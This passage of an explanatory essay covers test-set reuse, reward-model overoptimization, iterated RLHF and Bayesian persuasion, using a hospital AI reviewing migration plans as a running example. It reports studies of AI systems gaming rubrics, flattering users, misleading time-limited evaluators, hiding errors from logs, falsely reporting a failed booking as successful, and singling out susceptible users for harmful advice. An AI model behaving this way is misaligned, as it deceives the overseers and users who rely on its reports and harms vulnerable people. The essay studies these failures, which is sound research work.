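The protection requires a lot of data. Zheng estimates that scores accurate to 0.1 take about a thousand cases, and scores accurate to 0.01 take about a million. It also gives teams no feedback on small but real improvements. That mattered little when Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle photo contest, because the top ten hardly changed.

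A competitor with several accounts can get around the Ladder. A new account has no record to beat, so its first submission always gets a score. Zheng's error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. If the competitor opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder works exactly like an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt had noted the problem and suggested keeping a record for each place in the ranking instead of for each team.

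Small tests are another weakness. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated a contest with 1,000 measurements unrelated to the outcome and a leaderboard of about 40 cases. An attacker submitted the measurements one at a time, kept the last one that set a record, and then tried adding each of the others to it. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4, where 1 is no better than always guessing the average. From each published record, the attacker learned which measurement happened to fit those 40 cases.

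### How much reused tests suffer in practice

Ordinary leaderboards have shown less overfitting than the worst case suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings, which were based on separate data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Other researchers collected new images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that the field had reused for years. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert report in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) that accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on the new ImageNet. But most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, and the models stayed in nearly the same order.

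Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 models to measure how much reported accuracy rises when developers choose a model's settings by its test score instead of its score on separate data. It rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 comparisons, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings changed places when every model was tuned this way, but a model that had this advantage over its rivals moved up in 18 of the 40 comparisons. The experiment mostly measures the optimizer's curse rather than the effect of revision, because the developers' 30 candidate settings were chosen at random, without regard to earlier scores.

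AI systems that do machine learning research provide a closer comparison, since they read each result before deciding what to try next. Bertran and colleagues had agents built on Anthropic's Claude work on eight tasks, in some cases for several hundred rounds. The agents' scores on the reused data stayed close to their scores on data they never received feedback from. In a second set of runs, agents that learned only whether each model had beaten their previous best did as well as the agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. Apparently, the useful differences between strategies were large enough to detect from one bit of feedback per model.

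The same team tested how much information about the reused data had ended up in the agents' strategies. They compressed each strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the description to a new agent that had no access to that data. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. But the researchers also gave agents the reused data and told them to maximize their score on it by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on unseen data, and new agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce these gains.

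Erratic verdicts can look like overfitting. Earlier research agents tended to do worse the longer they searched. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with agents that scored their own work on changing samples of the data. The agents' average standing on Kaggle leaderboards was 56.8 out of 100 after a day and 56.3 after three days. When a separate program scored every attempt on the same hidden cases, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final program by its score on those cases worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on fresh ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky samples and scoring errors caused the earlier decline, though they expect that true overfitting could still appear with more computing power. An inconsistent reviewer may therefore do more harm than a consistent one who reads many drafts.

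Researchers have offered several explanations for why test set reuse has done so little damage. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* adds that models submitted to ImageNet make much the same predictions. Similar models get lucky on the same cases, so choosing the one with the highest score selects less for luck.

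The Ladder explanation assumes a single ranking, in which records become harder and harder to beat. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies tests that score several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. When many weightings are possible, a new submission can often be the best under one of them, and so it gets a response. The number of test cases needed in the worst case grows only with log k for any fixed number of criteria, but it grows with √k once the number of criteria is around log k.

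Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their submissions sent each question to one of two existing models at random. The attacker saw a submission's results only if no earlier submission had been at least as good on every criterion and better on one. It then combined the promising submissions by majority vote. In 95% of trials, the combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

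### Answering the hospital's AI

The manager at the hospital could send back a bare rejection, which reveals even less than one bit per draft if the loop stops at the first approval. The AI reaches its tenth draft only after nine rejections, so it could have written all ten in advance. The approved plan is then the first acceptable one on a fixed list, and the bound for a hundred drafts would be 0.03 instead of 0.10. But the AI doesn't find out what was wrong. The first draft lacked a way back to the old system, but the AI might respond by changing the order of the departments, and the manager would spend the hour reading drafts with the same fault.

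A rejection with reasons fixes that fault in one round and reveals much more than a yes-or-no verdict. If the manager's comment is one of a thousand that a manager might plausibly make, it carries about 10 bits, so ten such comments carry as much as a hundred yes-or-no verdicts. The AI learned something about the manager's patience from the request for a shorter plan, but nothing about the records. Comments that cover safety, cost and downtime also resemble Allouah and Duchi's tests with several criteria, because each draft can seem to improve on at least one of them.

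Asking a reviewer only which of two drafts is better isn't necessarily safer. Zheng describes a leaderboard that shows ranks but not scores. A competitor with two accounts changes one answer at a time, watches which account is ahead, and eventually learns every hidden answer.

Under a compromise modelled on the Ladder, the manager would have commented only on faults serious enough to block the plan. The manager would still have asked for a way back but would not have complained about the length, and the remark about the allergy notes would have stayed in the plan. But the manager would have had to read, or at least accept, nine pages of database fields.

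The hospital could also bring in a new reviewer for each draft. In the statistical setting, using new cases each round restores the original guarantee, because no draft depends on the cases that will test it. However, a hundred rounds with 4,000 new cases each take 400,000 cases. At the hospital, every new reviewer needs time to learn the project, and may ask the AI to undo a change that an earlier reviewer wanted for good reason. A new reviewer may also lack the same knowledge as the previous one. A second IT manager would probably still miss the allergy notes, while a pharmacist would catch them even after reading every earlier draft.

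Letting the proposer start over has the opposite effect. Suppose the software company files each draft as a new project, and the same manager reviews it without knowing about the others. The company can still compare all the verdicts, but the manager can no longer tell how many drafts came before this one or whether it clearly improves on them. The Ladder has the same problem when entrants open new accounts.

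### How a reviewer differs from a test

None of the error bounds gives a figure that applies to the manager. They measure the luck involved in picking n cases at random, and they assume that the answers to those cases are correct. The manager's knowledge is not a random sample of what can go wrong in a hospital. The manager already didn't know about the allergy notes before the first draft, when the manager had revealed nothing.

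Counting bits also doesn't distinguish between kinds of information. In the coin-flip example, what the competitor learned about those 4,000 answers was useless elsewhere, whereas the manager's request for a way to go back would improve a plan for almost any hospital. The count limits how closely the verdicts can fit a plan to its reviewer, but a long and detailed exchange may have mostly improved the plan.

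A test also gives the same submission the same score every time, whereas reviewers learn and can tire. After noticing that the first draft had no way to undo its steps, the manager might look for other missing safeguards in the second, or might be tired enough by the ninth to approve something that would have failed earlier. Learning can protect a reviewer, because a plan that fits the manager's old blind spots may not fit the new ones, but it doesn't guarantee steady progress. Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that add harder cases as models improve, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on them can stall after a few rounds.

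The count starts at zero, but a language model may have learned a good deal about its judge before the first verdict. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model that memorized test data during its original training would bypass their limits on feedback. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of such memorization across 20 benchmarks. Some publicly released base models, which developers use as the starting point for further training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for these questions lowered some models' scores considerably and changed their ranking. The hospital's AI may likewise have learned in training that busy managers approve short plans, and could leave out the allergy notes before this manager gives any verdict.

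## Training on reviewers' feedback, once and repeatedly

Developers often repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and each time the reviewers judge answers that earlier reviews helped to produce. Repeating it can correct mistakes about what the reviewers want, but it does much less to correct the reviewers' own mistakes.

### One round of RLHF

Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's AI wants to train it on the judgments of many hospital managers. The company begins with a policy π₀ that can already follow instructions. In the version of RLHF set out by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the policy writes two plans for each prompt x, and a manager picks the better one. The company then trains a reward model R to predict these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that a manager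 prefers plan A to plan B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, B) − R(x, A))).

If two plans have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a plan's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the managers' actual choices as probable as possible. If managers pick the shorter of two otherwise similar plans three times in four, the reward model learns to score it about 1.1 points higher, whether or not the missing text mattered.

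Finally, the company adjusts the policy π to raise the average value of

R(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The second term penalizes moving away from the original policy. An answer that has become 2.7 times as likely as before loses λ points. The average of the logarithm over the new policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers add the penalty because the reward model has learned only from comparisons between the original policy's answers, and its scores become less reliable as the answers change.

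### How real quality rises and then falls

Measuring the damage from unreliable scores would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human reviewers and defined its scores as the real quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimized a policy against the smaller models.

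At first, the small model's scores and real quality rose together. Then quality peaked and fell while the scores kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gain in real quality closely followed

d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain falls back to zero at twice the distance of the peak with best-of-n, and at about 2.7 times that distance with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

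The bell-curve model of a manager choosing among a hundred plans can't produce such a fall, because in that model choosing from more plans always gives a better winner on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the comparison data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text long after it stops helping.

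Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than guessing. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but it overoptimized by about the same amount. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve quality at any given distance, though this finding may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

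The simulated reviewer in the 2022 experiment could not be wrong, so the curves leave out part of the error that matters at the hospital. The manager sees s = q + e, a plan's real quality plus the manager's error. A reward model trained on the manager's choices adds an error m of its own, so the policy is really optimizing

r = q + e + m.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy exploits m. Their curves say nothing about e.

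### Repeating the round

One remedy for m is to ask the reviewers again. Iterated RLHF works as follows:

1. The current policy writes new pairs of answers.
2. Reviewers pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train a new reward model on these choices, often together with the older ones.
4. They optimize a policy against the new reward model and return to step 1 with the result.

If the first round taught the AI that long plans score well, the second round will contain many plans that are too long, and the managers can reject them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the total gain in quality is

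d(α − β log d + β log k).

Going from one round to four adds about 1.4βd, and going from four to eight adds only 0.7βd. The formula must fail at some point, since otherwise improvement would grow without limit as rounds were added.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated training on feedback directly, over four rounds. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate the reviewer. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models trained on the reviewer's choices had 70 million. In each round, the reviewer compared answers to 1,000 prompts. The team checked the results on 2,000 other prompts and ran almost every variant eight times with different random seeds.

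With each round, the gap between the reward model's scores and the reviewer's narrowed, and the policy reached higher real quality at the same distance (KL divergence) from its starting point. After one round, policies that went beyond a KL divergence of about 200 collapsed to negative quality scores, but after four rounds, policies that restarted from the original each time could go as far and still score above zero. For most variants the gains flattened after about three rounds, and every variant still overoptimized somewhat.

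The experiment varied three design choices. Pooling comparison data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a mixture of fixed size. Part of the advantage probably comes from having more data, because by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as the data from any one round.

The method of combining reward models from different rounds mattered less. The team tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score and averaging the models' weights. With small reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results of pooling the data.

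Restarting every round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When the team carried the latest policy into each new round, the policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average quality didn't get above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimization had made its answers less varied, so a better reward model could do little to improve it. The team also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. This improved average quality steadily but could not fix the runs that had gone badly wrong.

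At the hospital, a restart would mean giving the AI all of the manager's comments and asking for a new plan, instead of another edit of the third draft. The new plan might mention the free-text allergy notes again, because the AI would no longer be editing a draft that omitted them.

These results are good evidence that repeated review can help. But this simulated reviewer was also right by definition, so the four rounds reduced only m. If real managers would approve a plan that leaves the allergy notes behind, a more accurate reward model will better predict their approval, and the policy will get better at earning it.

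### When the loop settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analysed a more general loop. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the outcomes, it uses data the old model helped create. Wolf and colleagues note that a reward model also helps create its own later training data, because the next answers reviewers see come from a policy trained with that model.

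A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is judged on the data it gives rise to. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 50% and keeps retraining will move to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and will settle at 75%. That forecast is stable because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error. It overstates the chance of heads, which is then about 77%, but it makes the coin more predictable.

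Retraining settles in this example because the coin responds only weakly to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable model whenever

ε × L / c < 1.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, L limits how abruptly the slope of the error function can change, and c is the function's minimum curvature. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most the factor on the left, which is a fifth for the coin. If the data respond too strongly, the process may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. A review loop could swing similarly if a reward model scored long plans too highly, the policy wrote enormous ones, and the managers' complaints produced a new reward model that scored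 short plans too highly.

Developers can damp such swings by limiting how much the model changes at each step, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as regularized retraining. Pooling old and new comparisons probably has a similar effect. But RLHF generally doesn't meet the condition for guaranteed convergence, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a very different policy. So although they saw flattening after three rounds in their experiment, no theorem guarantees it.

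A loop that settles may also settle on a bad model. Stable and optimal models lie close together when the data change little in response to the model and the error function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where those conditions don't hold and retraining converges to the model with the highest error on the data that result from its use. Even an optimal reward model is optimal only at predicting verdicts. The hospital's loop could settle with the managers approving every plan, the reward model predicting every approval, and no plan mentioning the allergy notes. The feedback would then give the developers no reason to change anything.

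### Better judges and incomplete checklists

Training on rubrics lets researchers study these two kinds of error separately. A rubric is a checklist written for a particular prompt. An AI judge marks which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied items. The judge can misapply the checklist, and the checklist can omit something important.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three more capable AI models checked the answers, but their verdicts were not used in training. Under the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to satisfy rubric items only superficially. Early in the medical training, all three checkers rejected 39% of the items for which the model had newly gained credit, rising to 65%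 by the end. Under the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all wrongly credited cases, the item required several things and the judge gave credit to an answer that included only some of them.

The stronger judge still had to apply incomplete rubrics. Using the rubrics, the three checkers preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. They preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared overall quality without the rubrics. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on its being correct or on leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues present this imbalance as a likely but unproven explanation, and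 they trained only one model in each condition. A migration checklist that rewarded a timetable, a staffing plan and a way back to the old system would have the same weakness, because a plan that lost the allergy data could still satisfy every item.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides an AI judge's error into steady biases, such as higher marks for long answers, and random noise. Training mainly reinforces the biases, because noise doesn't consistently reward the same habit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the target less steady by omitting a random part of each rubric at every training step. Without dropout, a medical model's score from a stronger outside judge peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On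 science questions, the outside score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Omitting about half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points but hardly changed the peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing the rubrics before training starts. This can complement dropout, but it helps only with defects that the repair process finds.

### Training on users' reactions

The users of a commercial chatbot are its most numerous reviewers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chat model to earn more "Love" reactions. Giving predicted reactions a moderate weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%. But the model trained with the heavy weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, a fault that the reaction rate didn't reflect.

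The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which responded with admiration when a user claimed to be a god and a prophet, shows how such a problem can get through a company's tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

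Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people given the new version with people who keep the old one, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

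The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who rewarded agreement in the training data would also reward it in the test. The expert testers, who judged the model by a different standard, were the ones who noticed something wrong. In an earlier account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early.

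Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer record of repeated training, covering 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, Meta collected new conversations and comparisons, retrained its reward models, and trained the chat model again. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long A/B tests.

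Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. But a reward model based on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and engagement among people who used the characters fell by 2.9%. The model had also started using far more emojis. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning of overoptimization.

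A reward model can also go out of date within months. One that Meta trained on comparisons up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of that month's choices between prewritten replies, but only 57.5% of December's. For choices in live conversations in December, its accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. Retraining with the December comparisons raised the two December figures to 74% and 67%. However, Nie and colleagues' A/B tests measured engagement, which is how much people use the characters, not whether the conversations are good for them. The tests could therefore miss the kind of harm that OpenAI's missed.

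Repeated training can also pass a small error from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" chat personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that contained those words. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and two thirds of its mentions of goblins. But during training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality. OpenAI then found many of these words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of the examples for such training, so a later model could learn the habit by imitation. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the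 creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had.

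## How plans come to be written for the reader who approves them

Training an AI on approvals rewards it for whatever gets a plan approved, whether the AI changes the plan or only its description. A new description got the hospital's third draft approved.

An AI writing up a plan chooses which risks to mention, and whether the allergy notes appear on the first page or in a footnote on the eighth. Its summary can give the expected length of the shutdown or the longest likely one. It can make an overnight switch look short by comparing it with an alternative that would close the system for a week, and leave out an alternative that needs no shutdown. Every sentence in the plan may still be true. A reviewer with one hour needs someone to make these choices, because nobody could read a plan that included everything. But an AI that learns from approvals learns to make the choices that win approval,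 whether or not they inform the reviewer.

### Persuasion without a false statement

Even a perfectly rational reviewer who knows how the AI selects its information can be swayed by that selection, as Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The same numbers apply to the hospital.

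Suppose 30 of 100 migration plans are safe and the other 70 would lose data. The manager minds approving a dangerous plan just as much as rejecting a safe one, so they approve any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI gets credit only for approvals. The manager rejects all 100 plans if the AI discloses nothing, and approves the 30 safe ones if it discloses everything.

The AI can get more plans approved with a trial run that copies only some kinds of record. All 30 safe plans pass. So do 30 of the 70 dangerous ones, because the trial leaves out the records they would lose. The other 40 fail. The AI reports every result truthfully, and the manager knows all these figures. The manager rejects any plan that fails, because it must be dangerous. Half of the 60 plans that pass are safe, so the manager approves them all, which doubles approvals from 30 to 60.

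The trial doesn't help the manager make more correct decisions. Rejecting every plan would have been right for 70 plans out of 100. With the trial, the manager correctly rejects 40 plans and correctly approves 30, which is also 70. But the 30 mistakes are now dangerous plans that the hospital carries out, instead of safe plans that it turns down.

A stricter manager is harder to exploit. If a share p of plans is safe and the manager requires a confidence of t, where t is greater than p, the AI can get at most a share p/t approved. For example, if 30% of plans are safe and the manager requires 90% confidence, the AI can get at most a third of the plans approved, and only about one in ten of those is dangerous. If most plans were safe, the original manager would approve them all by default, so the AI would do best to disclose nothing.

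The effect also depends on the verdict being yes or no. With the trial, the manager considers 40 plans certain to be dangerous and 60 plans 50% likely to be safe, for an average chance of safety of 30%. Any disclosure rule the manager understands must give the same average. If the manager reported the estimated chance of safety and the AI got credit in proportion, the AI would earn no more from the weak trial than from a thorough one. Somebody at the hospital would still have to decide whether to go ahead, though.

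Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can commit to a rule. Here, the AI must choose the trial before it knows how the plan will do, and then report the result honestly. Without that commitment, it would have an incentive to report a pass for every plan, and a manager who realized this would ignore the reports. The assumption is reasonable in some settings, such as medical trials, where researchers must register the design before they enrol any patients. Full commitment isn't always necessary, because the outcome is the same if the AI can withhold results, as long as the manager knows which trial it ran and can verify whatever it reports. No other way of communicating with a rational manager gets more than 60% of plans approved.

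A trained model is, in a sense, committed to a way of disclosing information, because its weights stay fixed until the next update. But a real manager seldom knows what the model tends to disclose. If the manager takes every pass as proof that a plan is safe, a trial that no plan can fail will get all 100 plans approved.

### Convincing people who have a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reviewers working under time limits. In one task, a language model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the full passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computer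 science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

Training used automatic rewards in place of these people. One reward model for the reading task was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

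| Task and training reward | Rise in answers approved, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases, but the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent and came with convincing quotations or statistics, some invented. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's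 program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who check a few outputs by hand can be misled in the same way.

When the team instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and the models misled people much less. But in the reading task, the models were no longer rewarded for arguing clearly, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure.

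Later work has cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF has these effects. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code for the reading task cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, and it classified 86 to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models' input did not include the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

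Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. They then put the shortened passages back but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they ran the original code. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not everything else that went wrong. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they retrained only one of the three models.

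The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in that version, Wen's team argues that many companies also shorten inputs in training. The team had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model for arguments, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

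Both sides agree that the evaluators approved more wrong answers. They disagree about how often training takes place under such conditions. The hospital could easily create those conditions. If the AI has no access to the free-text notes and the managers judge each plan by its summary, training can make the plans more convincing but not safer for patients with allergies.

### Reviewers who see part of what happened

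More time would not have helped the evaluators if they had been unable to see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the AI sees everything but the reviewer sees only part of it, such as a log file. The reviewer works out from the log what probably happened and rates that. RLHF then favours actions that make the log look good.

The theory divides reviewer error in two. If s is the quality a reviewer sees and q is the real quality, then

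overestimation = max(0, s − q)

underestimation = max(0, q − s),

and the error e = s − q is overestimation minus underestimation. Now compare the policy that is best with the policy that looks best, assuming that neither is best by the other standard. The policy that looks best has a higher average s and a lower average q, so its average error is higher. This means that the reviewer must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

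Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better and the reviewer overestimates it more, and overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation but does worse work. They prove that RLHF produces at least one of the two under these conditions if the same events always leave the same log. Neither definition requires the AI to intend to deceive anyone.

In one example of deceptive inflation, an AI installs two pieces of software and can add a short command that discards error messages. Suppose the installation fails but the AI has used the command, so the log shows nothing. If the reviewer thinks it unlikely that the AI hid an error, the AI gets better ratings for hiding errors than for reporting them, and it learns to hide them.

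In the example of overjustification, a successful installation normally prints no message. A reviewer who suspects that the AI skipped the step rates an empty log poorly, so the AI learns to print a long one, even though the reviewer dislikes reading it. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

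More suspicion from the reviewer can replace omissions with excess detail. A hospital manager who trusts a clean transfer log encourages the AI to leave out failed records. If the manager starts to distrust short logs, the AI may produce nine pages about database fields instead.

Developers could correct for this if they knew exactly what the reviewer concludes from each log. Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour. It found the best behaviour in three, though the paper attributes one of these to luck. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same whether or not the AI had turned off the error messages, so developers could not infer from the reviewer's verdicts how much the reviewer objected to turning them off. Developers would have to estimate what real reviewers conclude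 from each log. The paper proves that small mistakes in this estimate do little harm, but only if knowing the reviewer's conclusions perfectly would have been enough to work out what the reviewer wants.

### Influence that builds over rounds

Repeated training can also teach an AI which reviewers are easiest to influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, the latest model held new conversations and trained on the new ratings.

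In one scenario, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

In another scenario, users described a harmful habit, and some gave good ratings to answers that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them from the conversation and encourage them, while giving suitable advice to nearly everyone else. The researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to single them out when the descriptions left out those traits. After training, two almost identical requests could get opposite advice because the users had different personalities. This model had adapted to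 its reviewers almost completely, by the working test of whether advice would change with a different reader and the same facts.

This may not show up in average scores. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the test scores.

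Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do the same. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is better evidence that real users can reward flattery in their ratings. Paid raters are harder to single out because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. But the hospital's AI has all the manager's comments in the conversation.

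The simulated users rated by fixed standards, but an AI may also change what its reviewer wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of a decision problem to cover this. It replaces the fixed function R that scores each action with a function R_θ, which depends on the person's state of mind θ. This state includes beliefs, preferences and emotions, and the AI's actions can change it.

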